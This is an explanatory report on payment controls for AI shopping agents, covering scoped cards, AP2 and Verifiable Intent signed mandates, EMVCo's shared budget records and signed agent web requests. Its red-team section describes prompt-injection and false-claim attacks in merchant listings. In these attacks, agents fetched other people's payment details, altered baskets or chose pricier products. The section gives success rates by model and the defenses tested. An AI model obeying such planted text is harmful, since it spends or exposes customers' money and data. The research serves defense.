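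An agent can pay with a scoped Visa or Mastercard card, send money to bank accounts in more than 80 countries, or transfer stablecoins. Rain enforces the limits on scoped cards itself. For bank payments and stablecoin transfers, it offers partners controls such as approved recipients and payment limits, so the customer's protection depends on how the partner sets them up. An impostor blocked by a card's merchant list might ask the agent for a stablecoin transfer instead, which the agent could make unless the partner had also restricted recipients.

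According to Sacra, an agent with a vault can also pay with a token linked to a card the customer already has. The customer's bank would then normally approve or decline the charge, while Rain does so for its own scoped cards. The two-issuer problem could therefore arise within a single vault. Rain is better placed to solve it here because its system would supply both means of payment, but it hasn't explained whether a vault's budget applies to their combined spending.

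Rain relies on other alliance members for parts of this product, with Turnkey securing the wallets and Basis Theory supporting the tokens. Rain designed the vaults to work with Visa's and Mastercard's agent programs. Agents' payments through Rain are still modest. Sacra reports that Malik put them at millions of dollars a month in November. By comparison, Rain's cardholders spent about $500 million at merchants in the Asia-Pacific region in the year to August, or more than $40 million a month.

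### What Stripe offers

Most of Rain's card controls are common. Stripe also issues virtual cards for agents. A business can limit spending per purchase or over a period, restrict cards to categories such as airlines and hotels, and issue cards that stop working after one task. A limit can apply to one card or to all of a cardholder's cards. If a business sets no spending limit, Stripe applies one of $500 a day.

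Stripe also lets the business approve or decline each charge itself. It sends the business the merchant's name, category and location, the amount, and any notes the business attached to the card, such as an order number or the name of the permitted merchant. By default, the business has two seconds to answer before Stripe applies the card's standard rules. This is more flexible than a fixed list because the business can use anything it knows about the agent's task. For example, it could decline a hotel charge if the agent had entered dates that didn't match the business's records. But Stripe's sample message doesn't include the dates of the stay, so the business would have to get them from the agent or the booking page.

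According to Stripe's guide, a business can change a card's limits at any time, or remove them for trusted agents. A business with the right access can also let an agent create cards through a connection that lets AI models operate Stripe's services. This is convenient for a company whose agents buy supplies all day, but riskier for a customer who expects a $300 limit to be final.

Rain's offer is more distinctive in its funding and the types of payment it covers. The customer's stablecoins back the card, and partners can apply the same kinds of limits to card purchases, bank payments and stablecoin transfers. But the difference is small, since Stripe now has prefunded wallets for agents as well as Bridge's stablecoin-backed cards, and Sacra notes that the wallets overlap directly with Rain's Agent Vaults. Rain says its vaults differ because partners can build them into their own apps, under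 their own brands.

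## Signed proof of what the customer asked for

A $300 card limit restricts what an agent can spend, but it doesn't show what the customer wanted to buy. Two newer designs put the customer's request into a signed message that the agent shows to merchants and payment companies. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, in March 2026. On 28 April, both companies gave their designs to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

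Both designs rely on digital signatures. A signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone can have. The signer's software reduces a message to a short code, called a hash, and uses the private key to compute a signature from it. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. If someone changes "$300" to "$400", the hash changes and the check fails. Hashes can also link documents, because a payment permission that contains the hash of one basket won't match any other basket. The check only shows which key produced the signature, so the recipient still has to know whose key it is and trust that nobody else could use it.

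### The two halves of an AP2 instruction

AP2 calls a signed permission a mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying, and the agent sends it to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, payee and payment method, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Both contain the hash of the same basket.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the version released in April 2026, divides the work among five roles:

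- The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the basket.
- The merchant sets the price and completes the sale.
- The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, holds the customer's payment details and releases a payment token.
- The merchant's payment processor collects the money.
- An approval screen, which AP2 calls the "trusted surface", shows customers what they are about to sign.

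One company can fill several roles. For example, the agent's developer can also supply the approval screen. But an AI model must not run that screen, and every party must check mandates with ordinary code that applies fixed rules.

### When the customer approves the final basket

If the customer is present, booking the hotel room goes as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the hotel signs it, which commits the hotel to its contents and price.
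2. The agent asks the credential provider for the customer's payment methods and selects one.
3. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the approval screen.
4. The customer reads them and confirms, for instance with a fingerprint. The approval screen then signs both.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the hotel. The hotel compares the mandate with the basket it signed and starts the payment.
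7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. The processor and the hotel then return signed receipts.

The card issuer approves or declines the charge as usual, and it can still ask the customer for a 3-D Secure check.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows either the customer or the company that provides the agent to make the signature in step 4. A customer signs with the key attached to a digital credential from a bank or another organization that merchants trust. The provider signs after the customer has agreed on its approval screen, and AP2 requires it to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach. Having the provider sign is simpler to set up, but merchants then depend on the provider for proof of consent, even in a dispute about its own agent.

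According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout can often replace this whole procedure, since the customer sees the final basket anyway. Its signed mandates are more useful when the customer isn't present for the purchase.

### When the customer is absent

A customer who won't be present for the purchase has to sign before there is a basket, so they sign "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a final purchase. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.

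Later the agent fills a basket and the hotel signs it. The agent uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact purchase, and presents each one with the open mandate it is based on. The hotel compares the basket with the customer's limits on the purchase. The credential provider compares the payment with the spending limits, as does the card network if it takes part. If a company doesn't recognize one of the limits, it must treat that limit as failed. It can then return an error that brings the customer back to approve the final basket.

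AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. It also forbids an agent from using the same open mandate for several overlapping purchases. Enforcement depends mainly on the agent's own software, because credential providers and networks may reject duplicates but don't have to.

### What each party may see

AP2 uses a credential format with selective disclosure, which lets the agent reveal some fields of a signed document and hide others without invalidating the signature. *SD-JWT-based Verifiable Digital Credentials (SD-JWT VC)* (Terbu, Fett and Campbell, 2026) sets out the rules for such credentials. If the customer would accept any of five hotels, the agent can show the chosen hotel its own entry and hide the other four.

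The hotel sees the basket, while the credential provider, the network and the payment processor see only a hash of it, along with the amount, the payee and the payment method. In a dispute, the parties can use that hash to match the basket to the payment record. AP2 also allows the network to pass the Payment Mandate to the card issuer, who would then see what the customer had authorized but not which nights the customer wanted.

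### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard's design starts with the card issuer. Legal Context Protocol, an independent project that summarizes agent standards, describes three layers:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Card issuer | A link between the customer and a card | About a year |
| Intent | Customer | The purchase or the limits on it | About 15 minutes if the customer approves the final purchase; 24 hours to 30 days if the agent acts alone |
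| Action | Agent | The purchase the agent has chosen | Used only when the agent acts alone |

According to agent-intent, the project that maintains the code and specification, an agent only forwards the signed approval when the customer is present. When acting alone, the agent selects the products, creates the checkout and signs the third layer with a key specified in the customer's instruction. In the project's example, a customer wants a racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular shop.

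The limits resemble AP2's. A separate draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, sorts them into limits on the purchase, such as permitted merchants and items, and limits on the payment, such as permitted payees. Verifiable Intent uses the same selective-disclosure format as AP2, so an agent can show each company only the fields that company needs.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* presents the result as proof that customers, merchants and issuers can all rely on, and says the company planned to build it into its Agent Pay program. A merchant can read the instruction before completing the sale and ask the customer for further confirmation, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*. The proof therefore seems able to prevent some bad purchases if the merchant chooses to do this, though some researchers regard it only as a record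 for settling disputes.

### The $300 trip as a signed instruction

Suppose the customer signs an instruction for the trip and then goes offline. In simplified form, with the limits on purchase and payment combined, it might look like this:

| Field | Customer's limit | Who checks it under AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Only the agent with this key | Every company that receives a mandate |
| Expiry | Friday at 6 p.m. | Every company that receives a mandate |
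| Merchants | One named hotel and one named railway | The merchants and the credential provider |
| Items | One double room and two return tickets | The merchants |
| Single payment | No more than $300 | The credential provider |
| Total | No more than $300 in two payments | The credential provider, for payments under the same mandate |
| Dates of stay | 12 to 14 March | Nobody, unless someone adds a rule for dates |

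The $340 charge fails. The credential provider compares the amount with the limit and refuses to issue a token, so the hotel never asks the issuer to approve the charge.

The charges of $200 and $150 are more awkward. AP2 has a running budget for repeated payments under one mandate, and the credential provider would refuse the second charge because it brings the total to $350. But AP2's list of items has to match a single basket in full, and the documentation doesn't support splitting the list between two merchants. The customer therefore seems to have three options:

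- Leave out the list of items and keep the shared budget. The agent could then buy anything that the hotel and the railway sell.
- Sign separate mandates for the hotel and the railway. Each could list its items, but this has the same drawbacks as using two cards with separate limits.
- Use a travel agency that sells both in one basket, which would come to $350 and fail.

Even the shared budget works only if one company can count both payments, or if several companies can do so using a common record like the one EMVCo has proposed.

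AP2's standard limits are little help against booking a hotel for the wrong dates. They include an "execution date", but this is the date of the payment. The list of items would cover the dates too if the hotel gave every combination of room and night its own item number, but the agent would then have to find the exact room before the customer signed. A new limit for travel dates would be better. AP2 allows anyone to define one by specifying its name, its format and how to check it. A hotel that didn't recognize the new limit would have to reject the purchase or bring the customer back, which would be inconvenient but safe.

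The hotel would also be the only company checking the dates, because the payment companies don't see the basket. A customer who is present can catch the error without any new rule if the basket includes the dates and the customer reads them.

The impostor's website fails if the customer's list names the real hotel, because the credential provider won't release a token for a payee that isn't on the list. The merchant's check is useless here, since the impostor would perform it. But the agent drafts the mandates, so it could put the impostor on the list by mistake, as it could with a Rain card. The customer would then have to spot the wrong web address on the approval screen, and AP2 doesn't require merchant entries to include a web address.

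### What a signature cannot show

Signatures stop anyone from changing an instruction after the customer signs it, but they don't show that the agent understood the request. If the customer asks for "next weekend" and the agent writes down the wrong dates, the signature protects the wrong dates. Under AP2, an agent is supposed to repeat the request back before it acts alone, which helps only if the customer notices the mistake.

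The agent may also have read something that changed its behavior. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text in a web page, product listing or other source to influence an AI model that reads it. AP2's documentation assumes that preventing these attacks is "infeasible" and requires developers to treat every AI model as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on the customer's limits to contain the damage.

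That works only if the limits are right. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer asks for a camera costing no more than $50. Misleading information from the merchant leads the agent to draft a permission for up to $80, with no restriction on who receives the money. A faulty update has also weakened the part of the agent that should question the higher amount. The customer sees the extra $30 described as room for checkout costs and approves it. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

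The team identified 48 threats to AP2 v0.2 and rated eight of them as high-risk in at least one configuration. It found no complete public AP2 deployment to test, so it built its own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against real customers.

### Red-team tests of AP2

Other researchers have measured success rates by acting as a "red team", which attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, published the first such study of AP2 in January. They built a shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. They ran ten trials in each of three conditions:

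- With ordinary product descriptions, the agent's rankings matched the request.
- When a product description contained hidden instructions, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted what the customer had asked for.
- When a malicious user tried to obtain other people's payment data, the agent exposed some in two trials and partly attempted to in three more.

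The study covered one model and one shopping request, used the earlier version of AP2, and tested no defenses. With only ten trials, a result of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%.

A much larger study followed in September. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested Google's unmodified sample code for AP2 v0.2, using invented customers and payment details. They assumed an honest customer and a dishonest merchant who could write anything in a product listing. The merchant's text had three different aims:

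| Aim of the attack | Model | Scenarios | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent fetch another person's payment details | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| Make the agent alter the basket, for example its price or payee | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Persuade the agent to choose a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73% |

The sample code used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by default. The success of the attacks on payment details and baskets depended heavily on wording. With the researchers' initial wording, they succeeded in only 32% and 14% of scenarios respectively, so the rates in the table apply to an attacker who has had time to refine the wording.

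The attack that steered the agent to a more expensive product used a false factual claim rather than instructions, for instance that the cheaper product was no longer available. On the $300 trip, a hotel might mislead the agent into booking a $240 room when a suitable $180 room was available. The merchant, amount and dates would all be within the customer's limits, so AP2 would not block the purchase. A customer who was present might also approve it, not knowing about the cheaper room.

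### Which models resisted

The false claims worked on all 17 versions of Google's models that the team tested, with success rates from 23% to 73%. They worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 41% of scenarios and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. Claude Opus 5 tended to check availability with the merchant, decline to recommend the unfamiliar, expensive brand, or suggest another option.

In another set of 32 scenarios, the attack succeeded every time against a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 3% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3 and never against Claude Opus 5. Across 27 models from six organizations, the average success rate was 72%.

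Newer or more expensive models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the more expensive product in 23% of the main scenarios, compared with 73% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer models since the study, so the rates may be out of date. But the increase between those two Google models is a good reason to test each new release instead of assuming the problem will go away.

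The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the most effective false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When it found the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12. It never did so with an otherwise identical page that lacked the claim. Google's safeguards apparently worked better on text from the user than on text from websites, which is where a shopping agent gets most of its information. In these trials, the assistant only recommended products and didn't spend money.

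### Poor choices in a simulated market

Agents can choose badly even when nobody tries to deceive them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some AI agents represented customers and others businesses. The customers' agents searched for suppliers, asked questions, received offers and paid. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants and building contractors, so the researchers could compare each purchase with the best one available.

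The best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but only when they were given ideal search results. They did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first offer it received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

An agent with this habit might book a mediocre $200 room because that hotel answered first, and ignore a better one at $170. The booking would be within the $300 limit, and no signature check would flag it. However, the study dates from October 2025, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. Current agents may compare offers more carefully, especially if their developers require them to collect several before choosing.

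### Proposed defenses

The easiest defense is to use the limits that AP2 already has. Louck and colleagues applied two of them to baskets that their attacks had altered. A list of permitted payees stopped all 634 payments to the wrong merchant. A spending limit equal to the expected price stopped all 534 inflated charges, but none of the 597 baskets with an unwanted extra item, because the total hadn't changed. Google's sample agent for absent customers sets both limits, but its sample for customers who are present sets neither, so a developer who copies the second sample gets neither protection.

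The team also designed three additional checks:

- The credential provider works out whose payment details to use from the customer's login, so the agent can't request anyone else's.
- Software compares the signed basket with the products and prices that the merchant originally displayed.
- The agent asks the customer before choosing the more expensive of two suitable products, unless the customer has set a budget.

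Comparing the basket with the listing caught every kind of altered basket in the tests without blocking any legitimate ones. It missed all 68 purchases in which a false claim had steered the agent to a more expensive product, because those baskets matched the listing exactly. Asking the customer would have flagged all 68, but it would also have interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a premium product where the customer had set no budget.

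Louck and colleagues suggest that customers can avoid these interruptions by stating a budget. But a budget also removes the protection for purchases within it. The customer on the $300 trip has set one, so the agent could switch from the $180 room to the $240 room without asking. A better rule for this customer would be for the agent to ask whenever it passes over a cheaper room that meets the request.

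Debi and colleagues recommend filtering outside text for hidden instructions before the model reads it. This can stop crude attacks, but the filter that Louck's team tested wrongly flagged 12% of legitimate text in a demanding test. Attackers who could see its verdicts and reword their text got 79% of their basket-altering instructions past it. Filters are also a poor defense against false claims, which may look like ordinary product information. Debi's team also recommends a check outside the AI model on any access to sensitive data, which doesn't depend on recognizing an attack.

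Aviv and colleagues focus on the approval screen, which they say should show the exact maximum amount, make clear if the agent may pay anyone, and block the signing of a limit higher than the customer set. This would have prevented the $80 camera purchase. They also built a scanner for weaknesses in AP2 systems. It found all six in one of their test setups but only one of two in another, so developers couldn't rely on it alone.

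Google has accepted the leak of payment details as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to fix it. The leak could still be reproduced in September.

### The FIDO working groups

Two groups at the FIDO Alliance are now responsible for turning these designs into standards. The Agentic Authentication group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, works on how customers delegate tasks to agents and how services recognize authorized agents. The Payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

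FIDO Alliance (2026) announced this work in April and promised progress reports, but neither group had a specification to publish at the time. FIDO's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, has written an article about the two designs, but it isn't enough for companies to build compatible systems. In September, researchers were still testing v0.2 of AP2, which predates the groups' work.

The Payments group could require some of the proposed defenses, such as comparing the basket with the original listing, and define a standard limit for travel dates. Visa and Mastercard lead this group and belong to Rain's alliance, so any weaknesses the alliance finds in its own tests could quickly reach people who can change the standard.

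## EMVCo's shared record of budgets and consent

Nobody can change an instruction after the customer signs it, so it can't show how much the agent has already spent. If the limit is $300 and the agent spends $200 at a hotel, the instruction it later shows the railway still has a limit of $300. Someone has to record the $200 where the next company can find it, and EMVCo has proposed a common system for this.

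EMVCo, whose specifications other companies use to build card-payment products, belongs to American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026). According to The Green Sheet, its specifications cover chip and contactless cards, QR codes, 3-D Secure checks and payment tokens. Visa and Mastercard, both founding members of Rain's alliance, are therefore also part-owners of the body behind this proposal.

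EMVCo announced in November 2025 that it was working on payments by agents (EMVCo, 2025). Its 2025 annual report, published in January 2026, describes a task force on digital identity and payments that supported the work (EMVCo, 2026). By April 2026, EMVCo had a separate Agentic Payments Task Force. Its first topics included consumer intent, trust in payments that agents start, and ways to protect privacy, according to Manahan (2026), EMVCo's director of engagement and operations.

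On 1 September, EMVCo (2026) released a draft called *EMV Agentic Payments – Framework for Specifications* and invited comments until the end of the month. EMVCo describes the draft as a foundation for possible specifications, so it is not yet a standard.

### What Intent Services would record

The draft's main idea is "Intent Services", a shared layer where payment companies could register, refer to, look up and manage a customer's intent before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo says the draft outlines the roles of the companies involved and the data fields for registering an intent, updating its status and letting authorized companies retrieve it. Finovate's *EMVCo Releases Framework for Card-Based Agentic Payments* explains that those companies need to know what the customer authorized, whether the permission is still valid and how much of it the agent has used.

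A record for the $300 trip might look like this (the fields are an illustration and not EMVCo's own list):

| Field | Entry for the trip | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number | One number for the whole trip | Never |
| Agent | The agent the customer chose | Only with the customer's approval |
| Limit | $300 in total | Only with the customer's approval |
| Permitted purchases | A hotel room for 12 to 14 March and train tickets | Only with the customer's approval |
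| Status | Active | When the permission expires or the customer withdraws it |
| Amount used | $0 | After each charge or refund |

Visa already offers a similar life cycle through Cybersource, a payment company it owns. Cybersource's *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* describes how an agent registers a purchase intent after the customer has enrolled a card and passed an identity check. The agent can update the intent if the customer changes the request, or cancel it if the customer decides not to buy. EMVCo wants different companies to be able to share such information.

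In Cybersource's system, the agent sends the updates. A shared budget would need a stricter rule, because an agent that could freely update the record could raise its own limit. EMVCo intends Intent Services to complement signed proof such as Verifiable Intent, so a signature could sensibly prove that the customer agreed to a new limit, while the record shows which limit currently applies.

EMVCo is concentrating on lasting permissions, such as those for repeat purchases and cumulative budgets. Subscription Insider describes a customer who tells an agent to reorder dog food when it runs low but to spend no more than $80 a month. In another example, the agent renews software subscriptions unless the price rises by more than 10%. The agent decides when to buy, so no merchant has a complete schedule of charges to check against.

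### The $350 trip with a shared record

If the agent pays the hotel $200 with one bank's card and the railway $150 with another's, both charges go through, even if each merchant checks the customer's signed $300 limit.

With a shared record, the same trip could go as follows:

1. The customer approves the $300 limit, and the agent's app registers it and receives a reference number.
2. The agent pays the hotel, and the reference number travels with the payment.
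3. The first bank looks up the record and finds $300 available. It reserves $200 and approves the charge, which leaves $100.
4. The agent tries to buy the $150 tickets with the other card, using the same reference number.
5. The second bank finds only $100 available and declines the charge.

The agent can now look for cheaper tickets or ask the customer for another $50. If it finds tickets for $90, the second bank approves the purchase and $10 remains.

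This works only if both payments lead to the same record. If the agent leaves out the reference number, the second bank sees an ordinary card charge. If the agent registers the trip twice, it has two budgets of $300. The banks could prevent the first problem by linking the record to the payment token, so that any charge with that token triggers a lookup. EMVCo expects the framework to help it identify improvements to its token specification, and this link would be a useful one. Requiring the customer's approval for every new record would help with duplicate registrations.

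If the same record also contained the dates the customer wanted, the issuer could compare them with the booked dates that some hotels send, and decline a booking for the wrong week. A similar comparison would catch the impostor's website if the record identified the real hotel, but not if the agent had registered the impostor by mistake.

### Two charges at the same moment

The running total can still go wrong if the agent buys the room and the tickets at the same time. Both banks check the record, find $300 available, and approve. The first bank then records $100 as the remaining budget (300 − 200). The second records $150 (300 − 150) and overwrites the first bank's figure. The customer has spent $350, but the record shows $150 still available. If the agent spent that too, the total would reach $500.

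The usual solution is to make checking and reserving a single step. The system handles one request at a time, so the second bank gets its answer only after the first bank has reserved its $200. This prevents the overspending, but the order of arrival determines what the customer gets. If the railway's request arrives first, it reserves $150, and the payment for the $200 room fails.

A reservation also needs a way to end. The first bank might reserve $200 and then decline the charge because the account is empty. Unless the bank releases the reservation, the customer loses $200 of the budget without buying anything. The same happens if a merchant never claims an approved payment, so the record would have to release the reservation when the approval expires. The bank would also have to correct the record when a merchant's final charge is higher than the amount reserved.

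### Refunds and withdrawn permission

If the hotel cancels the booking and refunds the full $200, the customer would probably expect the agent to be able to book another room. The available budget would then be:

**available = limit − reservations − completed charges + refunds**

If the agent has bought only the $200 room and the hotel keeps a $40 cancellation fee, the refund is $160 and the available budget is $300 − $200 + $160 = $260.

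The timing of refunds makes the budget harder to track. If the budget grows as soon as the hotel promises a refund, the agent can rebook immediately, but the customer overspends if the money never arrives. Waiting for the money is safer, but the agent may miss the last available room. A refund in hotel vouchers probably shouldn't restore the budget, because the customer doesn't get the cash back.

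Monthly budgets also need a rule for refunds. Suppose that in March the customer returns $80 of dog food the agent bought in February. If the refund increases the March budget, the agent can spend $160 that month. If it goes back to the February budget, the agent can't spend it, because February is over. Either rule is defensible, but every bank has to apply the same one. EMVCo includes activities after a transaction in the framework's scope, but its announcement doesn't give a rule for refunds.

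A shared record would be particularly useful when a customer withdraws permission. A signature remains mathematically valid after the customer changes their mind, and some instructions under Verifiable Intent last up to 30 days. If the customer cancels the trip on Monday night, the record's status could change to "withdrawn". The second bank would then decline Tuesday's payment for the train tickets, even though $100 remained in the budget.

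Withdrawing consent wouldn't undo the hotel payment that the first bank had already approved. The customer would still have to cancel the room under the hotel's terms. The record would have to keep accepting refunds after it stopped allowing purchases.

The record should also keep its old versions. If the customer raises the limit to $350 on Tuesday and disputes a payment made on Monday, the bank needs to know that Monday's limit was $300. PYMNTS points out that disputes about agents may require evidence of what the customer told the agent, how long the permission lasted and whether the purchase stayed within it. A time-stamped history would provide this evidence if the customer's request was recorded correctly.

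### Who would run the record

EMVCo's announcement calls Intent Services a shared layer but doesn't name an operator. EMVCo itself normally writes specifications and leaves others to build the systems, so it probably wouldn't hold the records. There are several candidates:

- Each card network could run its own service. This would fit existing systems, but if the agent used one Visa card and one Mastercard, the two networks would have to keep a common total.
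- The customer's bank could keep the record and answer requests from other banks. Many customers trust their bank with such information, but a rival bank might not want to depend on it.
- A digital wallet or the company behind the agent could keep it. That company would know the request best, but it would also be keeping the evidence about its own agent's mistakes.
- An independent company could serve everyone. It would be neutral in a dispute between networks, but someone would have to pay for it, and it would hold data about a very large number of purchases.

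The $300 limit would be easiest to enforce if each record had only one operator. Different customers could still have different operators, as long as banks could tell from the reference number which operator held the record.

### What the record could reveal

With a shared budget, the second bank can tell from the remaining $100 that the customer has spent $200 elsewhere, even if it can't see the hotel's name. The operator could see much more, including customers' planned and past purchases. A record of a hotel stay from 12 to 14 March, for example, shows when someone's home may be empty.

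Merchants are a particular concern because a hotel that can read the $300 limit knows how much the customer is prepared to spend and might steer the agent to a more expensive room. An impostor could set its price to use up whatever remains of the limit.

Even if merchants get only a yes or no when they ask whether a price fits the budget, they can work out the remaining balance by asking about different prices. Nine questions are enough to find any whole-dollar balance below $512, because each answer halves the number of possibilities. It would be safer to let only the issuer check the budget, or to accept only one question for each signed basket.

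Like AP2, Intent Services could limit what each company sees. For example, banks could receive the remaining budget, and the dates if they check them, but not the rest of the customer's plans. EMVCo says retrieving the data would require authorization, but its announcement doesn't specify what each kind of company could read or how long the operator would keep the data.

### Outages and payments without cards

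A bank that checks a shared record depends on a system it may not control, and it has only seconds to answer. If the record is unavailable, the bank can decline every agent's purchase, which protects the budget but leaves travelers without rooms, or it can rely on the signed instruction alone and approve anything up to $300. With two cards, the agent could then once again spend $600.

When an issuer's system is down, card networks can already approve or decline ordinary payments under rules that the issuer set in advance. Banks could similarly allow small purchases by agents during an outage. If each of two banks allowed $50 in total, the customer could overspend by at most $100. That would cover a taxi or a meal, but not the hotel room.

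EMVCo's work covers only card payments. If the agent pays $200 for the room by card and sends the railway $150 by bank transfer or in stablecoins, the record still shows $100 available. Products such as Rain's Agent Vaults let an agent use all three payment methods. Rain could keep the overall total itself, or report other payments to the shared record if a future specification allowed it. For now, a customer who wants a firm $300 limit from a card-only record would have to stop the agent from paying in other ways.

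### Reactions to the draft

Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) quotes Cliff Gray, a payments consultant at Lakeland Scientific, who has "real concerns" about letting software spend people's money and hopes EMVCo will be very cautious. Many consumers seem to share that caution. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) cites a survey in which 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize payments.

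Eric Grover of Intrepid Ventures welcomed the effort but expects slow progress. Competing card networks must agree on the technical details while also working with outside groups. EMVCo names four as partners: the FIDO Alliance, the OpenID Foundation, the OpenWallet Foundation and the web standards body W3C. The shared budget, for example, requires a common rule even for refunds, so agreement could take time.

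EMVCo's Associates, companies that contribute to its specifications, reviewed the draft before the public saw it. Public comments closed on 30 September, and two days later PYMNTS still described the framework as under development. No revised version had appeared by early December. No bank, merchant or network has to use Intent Services, so an agent with two cards can still spend the same $300 budget twice.

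## Telling an authorized agent from a fraudulent bot

Before an agent can spend any of the customer's $300, it has to get past the hotel's website, which may block it as a bot. Websites usually recognize automated visitors by their internet address or the browser name they give. Neither is much help in identifying an agent. Anyone can fake a browser name, and agents run on rented servers whose addresses change often, according to Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out, blocks good agents along with bad ones.

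Visa and Mastercard want agents to sign their web requests. Both companies build on Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard for signing automated traffic. They worked with Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites and first proposed Web Bot Auth.

### Registering an agent with Visa

In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent's developer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and registers the public one. *Securing agentic commerce*, Cloudflare's account of the work, explains that Visa and Mastercard each started with their own directory where merchants can look up public keys.

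To make payments, the developer also has to join Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's wider program for agents. Visa requires certification, security checks and a way for customers to approve purchases with a passkey tied to their device. The developer first works with test data in two environments, and Visa has to approve each move to the next stage.

### What the agent signs

Suppose the agent for the $300 trip has reached the hotel's checkout page. Along with its request, it sends a signature and a short description of what the signature covers:

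| Part of the request | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Website and page | The hotel's checkout page | Makes the signature useless on any other site or page |
| Key number | The agent's registered key | Shows which public key to look up |
| Start and expiry times | 10:00 and 10:08 | Limits how long the signature works |
| Nonce | A random value | Lets the hotel spot a copied request |
| Tag | "agent-payer-auth" | Shows that the agent is paying and not just browsing |

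The hotel, or a company such as Cloudflare on its behalf, then checks the request roughly as follows:

1. It looks for a signature. If there is none, the hotel's ordinary bot rules apply.
2. It fetches the public key from the network's directory, or uses a saved copy.
3. It checks that the signature has not expired and was never valid for more than eight minutes.
4. It checks that it has not seen the nonce before.
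5. It checks that the tag suits the page. A browsing tag isn't enough at checkout.
6. It rebuilds the signed text from the request and tests the signature with the public key.

The fourth step prevents a replay attack, in which someone copies a valid request and sends it again. The copy has a genuine signature, but the hotel rejects it because its nonce has already been used. The hotel only needs to store each nonce until the request's signature expires. If it runs several servers, they need to share a list of used nonces, or an attacker could send the copy to a server that hasn't received the original.

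Small errors in this procedure can shut out legitimate agents. The sample request in Mastercard's guide is valid for an hour, so it would fail the guide's eight-minute check. The sample code accepts Visa's two tags but not Mastercard's, so a merchant who copied it unchanged would turn away the agents that Mastercard had approved.

Rubail Birwadker, a Visa executive, describes the merchant's part as "no-code functionality" in VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. That may be true for a shop whose traffic provider does all the checking. But Cloudflare's *Accept agent traffic without getting scraped*, a page for an experimental merchant toolkit, sets out a four-week schedule, and enrolling with Visa can take longer than any technical step.

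### Mastercard's agentic tokens

Mastercard also registers and verifies each agent before it can pay through Mastercard's program, Agent Pay. The agent's developer must show that the agent confirms who the customer is, protects payment details and records the customer's request accurately, including quantities and limits. Mastercard then lets the agent use "agentic tokens", payment tokens that identify a purchase as made by an agent.

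For the hotel room, the customer logs in to the agent's platform and authorizes the purchase. The platform requests a token from the network, which may limit it to one use, one merchant or a set period. The agent types the token into the hotel's card form, where it looks like an ordinary card number, so the hotel doesn't have to change its checkout page. The hotel's payment processor passes the token on, and the network replaces it with the real card details before the request reaches the issuer.

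The agent is not allowed to pay with a card that the customer has saved at the hotel, even if it logs in to the customer's account to get the member price. A charge to a saved card would look like any other purchase from that account, so the issuer could not tell that an agent had made it.

In the published examples, the web signature covers the website and page but not the card details, so agents also sign the payment data, using the same key and nonce. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* explains how a merchant can use the signed payment data under either network's program. The agent sends a hash of the card number, expiry date and security code, and the merchant computes the same hash from the details it received through its form. If malicious code on the page has changed the card number, the hashes won't match, and the merchant should decline the payment.

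In some purchases the payment data arrives without a signed web request, and Mastercard tells merchants to skip the nonce comparison. A copy of the payment data could then pass the remaining checks. The hotel would have to keep its own list of payment nonces or rely on the token working only once.

### What reaches the issuer

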